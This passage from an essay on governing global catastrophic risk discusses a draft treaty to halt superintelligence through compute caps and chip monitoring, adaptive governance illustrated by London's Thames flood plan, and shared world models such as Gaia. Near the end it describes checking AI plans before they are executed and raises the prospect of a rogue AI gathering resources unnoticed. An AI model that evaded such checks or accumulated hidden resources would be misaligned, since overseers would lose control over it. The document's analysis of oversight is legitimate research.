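A treaty on one technology would need much less power than Bostrom's general solution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction. It shows in some detail what a central authority would need: universal membership, inspection, enforcement and protection against capture.

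Membership has to be nearly complete because one developer outside the agreement could defeat it. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. They therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition through an Executive Council and bring in other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after signing. Civilisation has survived those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think a single exception for superintelligence could be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

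They consider inspection feasible because training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips from supply records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level.

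Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its builders would no longer need approval. In Bostrom's terms, a danger that only states and large companies can create would be turning into one that individuals can create. The draft would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but think the rest would fail without it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for inspectors to interview.

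Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and states could escalate to disrupting a project by other means. This threat is credible against a small country, but against the United States or China, the only enforcer of comparable strength would be the other. The agreement between them would therefore depend on mutual deterrence as much as on the council's authority.

The people who run the system could capture it for their own ends. To guard against this, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency. Bostrom's proposal for surveillance systems is more technical. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system operated, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

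Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding restrictions later. In November 2025, they believed the full agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

### Is the world really vulnerable?

No one can test Bostrom's hypothesis directly. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Tabarrok (2022) points out that statistics cannot settle it until someone draws a black ball or the urn is empty. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities making the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even under present institutions.

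Nielsen takes the darker possibility seriously because a world can be vulnerable without any visible sign of it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium grains. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium. The heat would split the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire would burn everything in its path. The inhabitants would need to learn a good deal of chemistry to suspect the danger, and by then they would also know how to start the fire.

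In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor. He argues that technologies build on one another in ways researchers can chart, so they should look for the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares the task to repairing a car, which seems hopeless to its owner but routine to a mechanic. But nobody has the experience with black balls that a mechanic has with broken cars. A good map would also help the people it was meant to stop. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, refused to describe the simplest bomb he knew of. A physicist who read Taylor's guarded remarks later worked out a design.

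Another objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) separates groups that use mass violence as a means, with whom governments can sometimes negotiate, from groups that want destruction for its own sake. The second kind should be fewer, and probably less competent. Brewer also notes that very destructive acts already look feasible but still don't happen. Bostrom can reply that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and that competence matters less as a technology gets easier to use. Brewer's objection is good evidence about the present level of danger, but weaker evidence about a future in which an amateur could do what those groups could not. It also doesn't apply to the first-strike and global-warming cases, which involve ordinary motives.

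Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may increase the number of such people, so a global surveillance state might create some of the enemies it was built to catch. His example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for this claim. By Bostrom's reasoning about the residual, if halving the number of such people lowers the risk only a little, doubling it should not raise the risk much either.

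### Could defences keep up?

Tabarrok proposes faster progress as an alternative to control. He assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote. Vaccines and protective equipment, for example, might counter an engineered virus. When more people are inventing at once, the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or alongside it. If it arrives later, faster progress shortens the wait. He also doubts that governments can tell good technologies from bad ones well enough to slow only the bad.

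The conclusion follows if the assumption is true and if inventing an antidote is enough. But an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, and a vaccine then has to reach people everywhere. Vaccines sharply reduced COVID-19 death rates, but only after millions of people had died. Scher and colleagues expect a similar delay in cybersecurity between the first AI systems able to attack critical networks and the hardening of all those networks. They also think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology too difficult to defend against. That prediction concerns inventions nobody can yet describe, so it deserves less confidence than the argument about delay.

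Nielsen wants to speed up defences without relying on altruism. Companies that make the world safer capture only part of the benefit, so markets supply too little safety. He suggests taxing companies for the harms their technology imposes on others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax" modelled on carbon taxes. Governments could introduce such taxes without a world authority, but a company could escape them by moving to a country that doesn't impose them.

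### The danger from the authority itself

Brewer considers global surveillance under the most favourable assumptions: good people run it, it works extremely well, and the world has agreed to it democratically. She argues that even then it would discourage unpopular ideas and leave civilisation relying on a single defence. Without those assumptions, governments would have an incentive to extend the system to other offences and then to peaceful protest, and whoever controlled it could use it to stay in power indefinitely.

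Tabarrok doubts that a world state would even reduce the risk of catastrophe. Governments do not always want to solve the problems they have the power to solve. Many, for example, subsidise fossil fuels within their own borders. A world state would also want to keep the most dangerous weapons to prevent its subjects from rebelling. In many of history's deadliest events, states killed or starved people inside their own territory, and people under a world state could not flee to another country.

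Bostrom thinks a system built carefully in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, because it could keep frightened governments from building a cruder one in an emergency. Even if it raised that risk somewhat, he thinks the protection against catastrophe might be worth it. Scher and colleagues go further and argue that the greater danger of tyranny comes from having no treaty. If a company learned to control a superintelligence, they argue, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power.

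That reply is much more persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence soon. Scher and colleagues' plan is also easier to defend than Bostrom's imagined Panopticon because it concerns chips, data centres and a limited group of researchers, whereas the Panopticon would record everyone. The objection from tyranny is therefore strongest against a general authority, which has no obvious limit on what it could target.

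### Waiting for a crisis

Ordinary politics is unlikely to produce either kind of authority. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge binding global coordination on AI close to impossible under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it can choose to regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, which would make the inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft very hard to negotiate. Regulators are also poorly equipped. The EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act, while forecasts put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026.

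Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. A disaster shortens deadlines and weakens those who would normally block a decision. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, states agreed to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had prevented. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital. Governments could act quickly because the crisis hurt every major economy at once and because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed.

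Other crises led to less change. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 is a harder case for the argument because governments acted separately even though the pandemic harmed every major power and the World Health Organization already had emergency procedures. Even the successes fell well short of a central authority. The Financial Stability Board, for example, coordinates national regulators but cannot compel them.

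Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for a crisis, though they do not welcome one. They recommend ready-made treaties with agreed red lines, emergency powers for national AI safety institutes, ways to shut models down, and private channels between rival governments. To make drafting possible now, Chatham House would postpone the questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until a treaty is due to enter into force. This would help negotiators start, but those questions decide whether an authority has any power, and they would have to be settled in the middle of an emergency.

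Bostrom agrees that disaster can change politics. He expects that the public would support even the Panopticon if home-made bombs had destroyed a few great cities. But a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, and there might be only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which would create some of the danger of tyranny before any emergency justified it. Preparing treaties for a crisis avoids that danger, but works only if the first disaster is small enough that governments can still sign them.

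## Adaptive governance for complex networks

Fisher and Sandberg think most schemes for governing global catastrophic risk have a "fatal logical flaw" because they start with an institution and then ask which dangers it could handle. Advocates of a stronger UN and advocates of a central authority both do this. Fisher and Sandberg think designers should first study how the risks behave and then ask what kind of governance would suit them. Since most global risks behave as complex adaptive networks, the pair derive their requirements for governance from the known properties of such networks.

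Fisher and Sandberg take their diagnosis of existing institutions from Tom Pegram and Julia Kreienkamp of University College London. Governments designed bodies such as the Security Council for problems whose parts interact in fixed ways, so that officials can trace each effect to a cause and write a rule about it. Pandemics and financial crises do not work like that. Fisher and Sandberg therefore reject Abdenur's plan to strengthen the existing system, which they consider wrong in principle and dangerous in practice.

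### The New Shape competition

Fisher refined this argument through a competition he did not win. In November 2016, the Global Challenges Foundation offered up to $5 million for better ways of governing global catastrophic risk. Fisher (2018), in *Global challenges*, recalls that the "New Shape" competition drew 2,702 entrants from 122 countries. Fourteen finalists, including him, presented their ideas in Stockholm in May 2018, and the judges chose three winners.

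Natalie Samarasinghe proposed giving businesses, campaign groups and young people a place in the UN's governing structures, and having outside organisations bid for contracts to take over its development work. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff proposed a new UN Charter with a directly elected General Assembly, a second chamber for civil society, a human rights tribunal and a fixed share of members' indirect taxes. Soushiant Zanganehpour wanted to combine a blockchain-based identity system with an AI platform on which citizens anywhere could develop policies and budgets.

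Fisher thought the winners had persuaded the judges that they had a practical way to make decisions fairer, but he still wanted to know how any of the designs would cope with a fast cascade across several risks. His own entry was an international insurer that would collect premiums from states, advise them and help finance joint projects to reduce risk. It too began with a favoured institution, whereas his 2022 paper with Sandberg begins with the requirements.

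### Five necessary conditions

Fisher and Sandberg list five conditions that they consider necessary for governing these risks, though perhaps not sufficient.

Officials have to accept that they usually cannot predict or control a complex network and that their own actions are part of it. Politicians are tempted to claim otherwise because people want certainty. The political scientist James Scott described a common result, in which officials fail to understand a confusing reality, blame it for being irrational, imagine a tidier version and impose it by force. Fisher and Sandberg see a mild form of this in the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians often imposed simple mask-wearing rules on a complex situation.

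**Flexibility and speed.** A network can change abruptly and irreversibly, so governments have to decide quickly and be able to change course. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety describes how much flexibility a regulator needs. Suppose that 12 kinds of disturbance can strike a system, that the regulator has three possible responses, and that no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. The regulator must then use at least one response for four or more disturbances, so it cannot keep the number of possible outcomes below four. Guaranteeing a single outcome would take 12 responses. A government facing the whole world economy would therefore seem to need an impossible number of responses.

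Guy Peters, Jon Pierre and Victor Galaz dispute that governments need so much variety. Their example is the rice farmers of Bali, who copy their most successful neighbours and have survived centuries of political upheaval and war with this one rule. Copying can lead to a decent harvest after a drought or a plague of insects, which breaks the calculation's assumption that a response cannot give the same result for different disturbances. Fisher and Sandberg largely accept this. They suggest that a government needs to be more flexible than its environment, and that it may do best to concentrate on a few decisions it can change quickly. However, copying works only when a neighbour has already coped, so it helps little against a danger nobody has faced before.

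**Integrated monitoring and action.** Information about a network is useful only if someone can act on it in time. If health workers could trace every contact of every infected person, they could isolate those people and bring an epidemic under control. Regulators can also monitor the connections in a network. The OECD's *Strategies to Govern Systemic Risks* describes research at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria on taxing each financial transaction in proportion to the risk it adds to the whole financial network. In the researchers' simulations, the tax reshaped the network and made a collapse considerably less likely.

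Monitoring can also fail because of Goodhart's law: an indicator tends to lose its value once officials make it a target, because people start trying to improve the indicator itself. A deeper worry is that monitoring changes the network, so the monitors would have to predict the effects of their own predictions, and so on without end. Fisher and Sandberg reply that engineers already build control systems that take account of their own predictions, which work because a good approximation is enough.

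**Cooperation and coordination.** Joint action often goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will allow, a tendency known as the law of the least ambitious programme. Fisher compares the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The Montreal Protocol offered poorer countries money and advice and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so small states had good reason to join once the large ones had. Substitutes for the banned chemicals also existed. The Kyoto Protocol lacked the support of the United States, whose Senate had opposed any agreement that set limits for rich countries but not developing ones.

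**Resilience and preparedness.** Some shocks will come without warning, so societies need to invest beforehand in coping with them. Urban farms and local sources of water and power are less likely to fail all at once than a fully centralised supply. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group, has studied food stockpiles, greenhouses for dim sunlight and protein from microbes as ways to feed people if volcanic dust blocks the sun. Planners also have to decide whether to restore the old system or adapt to a new one, since these require different investments. Fisher and Sandberg suspect that persuading those in power to pay in advance is the hardest problem.

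### Scoring 14 proposals

Fisher and Sandberg then judge 14 proposals from the research literature against the five conditions.

| Conditions met | Proposals |
|---|---|
| All five | Balancing control and emergence; adaptive policies for deep uncertainty; dynamic adaptive policy pathways |
| All five, with reservations | Resilience thinking; sensitive intervention points; a reframed decision theory |
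| Four | Planning for multiple plausible futures |
| Two or three, some only in part | Decision theory with thresholds; scenario planning; "act local, think global" |
| One | Dispersed authority; orchestrating interactions between institutions; catalytic probes |
| Depends on the situation | Adaptive management |

The idea of balancing control and emergence comes from research on supply chains. A manufacturer that controls its suppliers too tightly loses their inventiveness, while one that leaves them entirely alone cannot plan its own work. Sensitive intervention points are places where feedback amplifies a small push. Early subsidies for solar panels are an example, because higher production lowered the price, which raised demand. A push can also backfire, as when Australians introduced cane toads to control pests.

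Fisher and Sandberg prefer adaptive policies, an approach to deep uncertainty developed by Warren Walker and colleagues. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. A government facing deep uncertainty can prepare for the worst case, make sure it can recover quickly, or plan in advance to change its policy if conditions worsen. Adaptive policies are the third option, and Fisher and Sandberg would use the other high-scoring proposals to support them.

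### Adapting London's flood defences

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways turn this preference into a procedure. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, start from the observation that any policy may stop achieving its objectives as conditions change, and they call the point at which this happens an adaptation tipping point. Planners set out the alternative routes, often in a diagram like a metro map, and commit only to the first steps. They also choose signals to monitor so that they know when to switch routes.

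Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for London's flood defences, works this way. It centres on the Thames Barrier, whose movable gates close against storm tides. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and 586,000 homes. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise over the century, so the planners tied each set of works to a measurable threshold.

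The planners first chose the actions. Every route begins with maintaining the existing defences and then raising those downstream of the barrier. The planners postponed the most expensive decision, about the barrier itself. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the plan, describes four options: raising the present barrier, adding areas where floodwater can collect, building a new barrier downstream, or building one with locks that could also close on ordinary high tides.

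The next step was to define the triggers. Two use the water level with a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any year, measured in metres above the national reference level.

| Action | Trigger | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences | That level passes 5.24 m at Southend | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
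| Improve or replace the barrier | That level passes 6.5 m at the barrier | Decide by 2050, finish by 2070 | Decide by 2040, finish by 2070 |

Closing the barrier more than 50 times a year would leave too little time for maintenance. Once engineers have raised the upstream walls, operators can let higher tides through and close the gates less often. The work must be finished before the river reaches the trigger, so the planners estimate when that will happen and count back.

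The Environment Agency monitors the Thames estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. Its first review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than projected. The next review found the rise in line with the plan, but *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the barrier was closing more often, which suggested raising the upstream defences sooner. The agency could have missed this if it had monitored only the sea level.

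The Environment Agency then brought forward the upstream works by 15 years and the decision on the barrier by ten, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The original plan had favoured two of the barrier options, but in a new economic review the options differed much less in their costs and benefits, so the agency kept every option open.

The plan for the Thames may change again. In August 2026, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that London would need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned, around 2050. The current plan allows 30 years between the decision and completion, so the decision would have been due in 2020. Even the 20 years allowed in the original plan would require a decision by 2030. Monitoring can show that a plan is too slow when there is no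 longer enough time to build.

The Thames plan also depends on many separate agents. The Environment Agency acknowledges that landowners and other flood-risk authorities have to act too, and its partners told it that it needed to clarify who was responsible for what. But they all work under one national legal system, and they can measure the danger in metres. States have no comparable measure for the risk of nuclear war, and a five-year review is far too slow for a pandemic. The procedure fits climate change much better than either of those dangers.

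### Weak points in the argument

Fisher and Sandberg base their five conditions on reasoning about the properties of complex networks. They give examples but do not compare a sample of successful and failed institutions to see whether the successes met the conditions. A single success that lacked one of the conditions would show that it is not strictly necessary. Fisher counts the Montreal Protocol as a success, although he and Sandberg know of no existing system that meets all five conditions. These positions may be consistent, because he classes damage to the ozone layer as a threat with predictable consequences. But then the conditions apply only to less predictable risks, and governments would need a way to tell in advance which risks those are.

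The scores are also the paper's own judgements, and it reports no independent check. Its table lists sensitive intervention points as meeting all five conditions, one of them doubtfully, but its text says the method does not strictly require either recognition or resilience. The three proposals that meet only one condition all come from one 30-page collection of short essays, and the essay on dispersed authority takes up about five pages. That essay's low score may partly reflect its length, so the score is weak evidence against polycentric governance. The highest scores went mainly to methods designed for uncertain or complex systems, so it is unsurprising that they did well on conditions derived from complexity.

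A more practical difficulty is that most of the high-scoring proposals are planning methods. They do not specify who would set the triggers for the whole world, who would pay, or what would happen to a state that ignored them. If nobody has a duty to act on a trigger, it would only provide a warning. Fisher and Sandberg acknowledge part of this gap and call for "bridging organizations" to connect different levels of government, along with trust and leaders who understand complexity, but they leave the details to a later paper. The OECD chapter adds that in a dense network it is hard to establish who caused a disruption, and therefore who should be held responsible.

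These objections weaken the general advice less, because planning to revise a policy is sensible whenever the future is uncertain, whether or not all five conditions are necessary. Adaptive governance is better understood as a way of running institutions than as an alternative to them. Both a central authority and the parties to a patchwork of treaties could use it.

### Simple and complex approaches to existential risk

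Researchers also disagree about whether thinking in terms of networks changes any conclusion about the gravest risks. In the late 2022 talk *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the researcher Gideon Futerman criticises the usual approach in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. This approach, which Futerman calls "simple", treats AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as largely separate hazards and concentrates on the biggest. The "complex" approach also covers vulnerability, exposure (whether people come into contact with a hazard at all) and how people respond.

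Climate change is the main test case. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from it at 0.1 per cent. Futerman thinks people who make such estimates look for one mechanism powerful enough to cause collapse and overlook combinations. He imagines a deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade. Governments cut transport to contain it, and the shortages combine with climate damage to cause famines across the world, although neither problem would have been fatal alone. When pressed for a number, he said that climate change might add anything from less than 0.01 to 2 percentage points to the total risk, a wide range that includes Ord's estimate.

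John Halstead, who had written a long report that rated the risk from climate change much lower, replied in the discussion below the talk. He pointed out that economic models typically find that warming would leave global GDP 1 to 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise be, with living standards still higher than today's. He also said that his report had already followed chains of effects, for example from climate change to civil conflict, political instability and war between states.

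Halstead's main objection was that the argument from cascades "proves too much". If climate change could bring down civilisation through indirect effects, then so could many other problems of similar economic size, such as antimicrobial resistance, bad monetary policy and housing regulation. Collapse would then be almost certain, and it would be hard to explain why it had not already happened. Societies in the 1920s were poorer and less able to cope with bad weather, yet their disasters did not set off a global collapse. He added that cascades would not change which risks rank highest, because AI and engineered weapons could cause them too.

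His conclusion about doom is stronger than his figures support. He suggested that each problem might carry a risk of between 0.01 and 1 percentage point, and he named 11 besides climate change. Even if all 12 were at the top of that range and independent, their combined risk would be about 11 per cent. That is alarming, but reaching 95 per cent would take about 300 such problems.

Futerman answered the historical point by saying that the world economy has been this tightly connected for only a short time. If the chance of a global cascade were 5 per cent per century, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be about 97 per cent, so the lack of one to date is weak evidence that the risk is low. For the same reason, his view is very hard to test. He also argued that economic models work best close to present conditions and badly at the extremes. Halstead replied that newer models draw on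 a large literature about 5 °C of warming and still show nothing close to collapse. Halstead has the better case on the narrower question of how to rank the risks, because Futerman did not describe a specific cascade that would move climate change above AI or engineered pandemics.

Interactions between hazards need not make things worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrated latent risk with a war that interrupts a scheme to cool the planet. Futerman studied this case for a nuclear war and found that the scheme would probably slightly moderate the war's effects on the climate.

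Ord welcomed the complex approach but said he would start with a simple model and add complexity only to correct a glaring fault. He was happy to wait for supporters of the complex approach to produce important results. Another participant offered such a result from research on how islands would cope with global disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road and has closed its only oil refinery, so distribution depends on imported fuel. A list of hazards would probably not have revealed that weakness, and the government could address it without first deciding which catastrophe was most likely.

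Sandberg's own view allows for both approaches. As Futerman reports it, the network of risks has a densely connected core, where analysts have to deal with complexity, and an outer region with few connections, where they can study hazards one at a time. How much of the total danger lies in the core remains in dispute.

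## Shared world models linking people, institutions and machines

Adaptive governance depends on predicting what a policy would do, and for most global risks the necessary knowledge is scattered. Epidemiologists, grain traders and power companies each model their own part of the world, but few of these models are linked. A shared world model would connect them, so that a health ministry that wanted to close a border could check the effect on food imports before giving the order. Two groups have designed such systems in some detail, but neither has built one at close to the intended scale.

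### FuturICT's bid for a billion euros

In 2012 the European Union was planning to spend €1 billion on each of two research "flagships" over ten years. Helbing (2013), in *Introduction*, explained the reasoning behind one bid, FuturICT, whose scientific committee he chaired. He wanted to extend the principle of his self-organising traffic lights to all of society, which would require real-time measurements and short-term predictions on a global scale.

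FuturICT (2012), the summary of a 620-page proposal, divides the planned system into three parts. A "Planetary Nervous System" would gather data from phones, sensors, social media and public infrastructure to continuously measure the state of the world. A "Living Earth Simulator" would feed those measurements into models of society, the economy, technology and the environment. A "Global Participatory Platform" would let citizens, companies and officials question the models and add their own. The bid had about 2,000 supporters and offers of more than €90 million in matching support.

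*Towards a Living Earth Simulator* (Paolucci, Kossman and colleagues, 2013) describes the simulator as a federation of many models. Users would ask it what is happening now, what would happen if a policy changed, and what might come next. One example is GLEAM, an existing pandemic model that combines data on where people live and how they travel with a model of how a disease spreads. In a simulated pandemic like the 2009 swine flu, giving antivirals to 30 per cent of people with symptoms delayed the epidemic by several weeks.

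Paolucci and colleagues rule out long-term forecasts. They compare society to a growing pile of sand, where a large avalanche is certain to happen but at an unknown time. They would use the simulator to find signs that a system had become unstable, and changes to its structure that might make it safer. Gizmodo reported a bolder claim by Helbing, that the simulator would predict recessions and disease outbreaks before they took hold.

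*A planetary nervous system for social mining and collective awareness* (2013) compares the simulator to a mind that rehearses an action before taking it. People would use the simulator to test policies before adopting them, though its predictions would be unreliable and useful only for short periods.

A sceptic quoted by Gizmodo objected that the world already knows enough about problems such as climate change and extreme poverty but fails to act. The objection is fair for obvious dangers, but it applies less to side effects that nobody has worked out, such as how a travel ban would affect the supply of medicines.

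CORDIS's *Flagships of Science* records that on 28 January 2013 the European Commission chose projects on graphene and the human brain from six finalists. Only two could win, so FuturICT's rejection is weak evidence against its idea.

Its successors were far smaller. *NERVOUSNET* (Helbing, 2016) described a version of the sensor network that volunteers would run on their own phones. The software could already read a phone's sensors, disguise the owner's identity and let the owner stop sharing data. The team had yet to build the early-warning system, the disaster-response app and the scheme for rewarding contributors. Helbing also expected trouble attracting users and hoped that games and small payments would help.

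Nobody has built the global simulator. According to FLAG-ERA's *FuturICT 2.0* (2016), the next project received €2.6 million over three years, about 1/380 of the original sum. It shifted its focus to money and incentives. *Finance 4.0*, by Dapp, Helbing and Klauser, presents a concept and a "little demonstrator" for a financial system in which communities issue digital tokens to reward sustainable behaviour.

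### How the Gaia Network would work

FuturICT needed a large grant before it could be of much use. *Gaia Network* (Kaufmann and Leventov, 2023) proposed a system that could start small and spread as the Web did, with causal models instead of pages.

An agent joins the network by publishing a model of something specific, such as one field or all the world's farms. It attaches a machine-readable description of what the model covers, which data feed it and which actions it can influence. The network doesn't need a single agreed model of each thing, because several agents can publish rival models and users can choose whichever predicts best for them.

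Estimates then pass between the models. In the designers' main example, a plant geneticist is testing a new strain of maize. Her analysis needs a starting figure for the drought tolerance of ordinary maize, which she would normally have to find in published papers. On the network, she labels that quantity with a term from a common vocabulary, and her software fetches a weighted average of what other studies have found. After analysing her own harvest, she publishes an updated estimate but not her raw data. The estimate flows to other maize studies and up to broader models, such as a forecast of global food security.

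When an agent receives a contribution, it calculates how much the contribution improved its own model and credits the source accordingly. Each agent also decides how far to trust each source, perhaps based on the source's past record or on who vouches for it. Two agents could therefore get different averages for the same quantity, at least until they agree on which sources deserve the most weight.

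People and institutions would consult the shared models through decision tools. A manager planting 30,000 hectares in the American Midwest could compare seeds and methods by their likely effects on the next harvest and on the soil in the long run. A food company could test its suppliers against several possible droughts. The tools might also design contracts that make a joint plan worthwhile for everyone in it. Such contracts would matter most for global risk, where each agent often gains by doing the dangerous thing, but the designers left them to a later paper.

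### Free energy as a unit of account

The credits need a unit, and Kaufmann and Leventov chose the reduction in free energy, a statistical quantity named after a similar one in physics. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, derive a relation equivalent to

F = D − ln p(o).

Here o is the data an agent has observed, and p(o) is the probability of those data under its model. The more surprising the data, the larger −ln p(o) is. D measures how far the agent's beliefs are from those that its model and the data imply, and it is zero when the two match. Free energy is therefore high when an agent has a poor model or reasons badly from it.

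Suppose a farm's model gave last year's harvest a probability of 0.1, and would have given it 0.4 with a neighbour's estimate of soil quality. If D is zero in both cases, free energy falls from 2.30 to 0.92, and the neighbour earns a credit of 1.39.

The approach is attractive because one scale can cover data, models and plans. A related quantity, expected free energy, scores a plan by how well its likely outcomes match the agent's preferences and by how much the agent would learn. But a credit for reducing surprise does not depend on what is at stake, so the neighbour would earn the same 1.39 for an equal improvement in a model of a lethal virus. The credits are also specific to each agent, since the same fact is worth more to one than to another. Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge that turning them into prices would take further work.

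### Pooling estimates and pooling mistakes

The averaging itself is ordinary statistics. Suppose one team estimates that a plot of land stores 10 tonnes of carbon, with a standard deviation of 2, and another estimates 16 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 4. The usual method weights each estimate by one over the square of its standard deviation. The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the first estimate counts four times as much:

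(4 × 10 + 1 × 16) / 5 = 11.2.

The weights add up to 5/16, and the pooled standard deviation is the square root of 16/5, or about 1.8. The pooled estimate is more certain than either estimate alone.

This works only if the two teams' errors are independent. If both used the same badly calibrated satellite, their errors would tend to go in the same direction. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the true standard deviation of the pooled estimate would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, but the software would still report 1.8. The first team's estimate alone, with a standard deviation of 2, would then be more reliable than the pooled one.

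Adding teams makes the overconfidence worse. Suppose each team's error has a standard deviation of 2, and the satellite they all use contributes a component of that error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Teams pooled | Reported standard deviation | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With 100 teams, the true uncertainty is five times what the software reports. The satellite's error never averages out, however many teams join.

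Kaufmann and Leventov expect the network to correct its mistakes. It would keep every past contribution, so agents could go back and give less weight to sources that turned out to be bad. False models would add noise without erasing good ones. They argue that exposure to more kinds of error would make the network stronger, as infections train an immune system.

The argument is reasonable for errors that later observations expose. A farmer learns within the year that a predicted harvest has failed, but a model of how a nuclear crisis escalates may not face a comparable test until it is too late. Some of Gaia's features would also make a shared error harder to find. Because only estimates are shared, a user may not be able to tell that two of them rely on data from the same satellite. If the user's own data also come from that satellite, a source with the same fault will seem to improve the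 user's model and an accurate source will seem to make it worse, so the credits would reward the faulty source.

Kaufmann and Leventov also point out that if an agent gives a possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it. Modellers often do this without noticing, by building a model too simple to include the possibility. If every model on the network omitted a hazard, no evidence could lead the network to assign it any probability.

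### Checking an AI system's plans in advance

Kaufmann and Leventov presented Gaia as a more practical route to the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal by the AI safety researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple. He proposed that people use advanced AI to build a detailed simulation of the world and record at least their rough preferences about the world's future. An AI system would then suggest a plan. Before anyone carried it out, checkers would try to prove that the plan respected those preferences and avoided catastrophe in the simulation. Such a proof protects the real world only if the simulation includes everything that matters to the plan.

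Dalrymple's design keeps modelling well apart from action. In Gaia, the agent that models a field also recommends what to do with it, so it finds out quickly when it is wrong. Gaia also accepts approximate probabilities, whereas Dalrymple wants strict proofs. Leventov says that Dalrymple's plan depends on AI that can do more than 99 per cent of the technical work, and that Gaia would also need a lot of help from AI, though less.

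The designers hope safety will be a by-product. People would join to get better harvests or cheaper research, and decision tools could then use their models to estimate the harm an AI system's next action might do. If much of the economy ran through the network, a rogue AI would also find it harder to gather resources unnoticed. But an AI company could stay outside Gaia, just as a developer could refuse to join a treaty. When a reader asked why such a company would take part, Leventov suggested that it might become convinced the approach was safe, or that other users might put it under economic pressure. He added that every AI safety plan faces this question, which is true but doesn't solve the problem for Gaia.

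### The pilot and what followed

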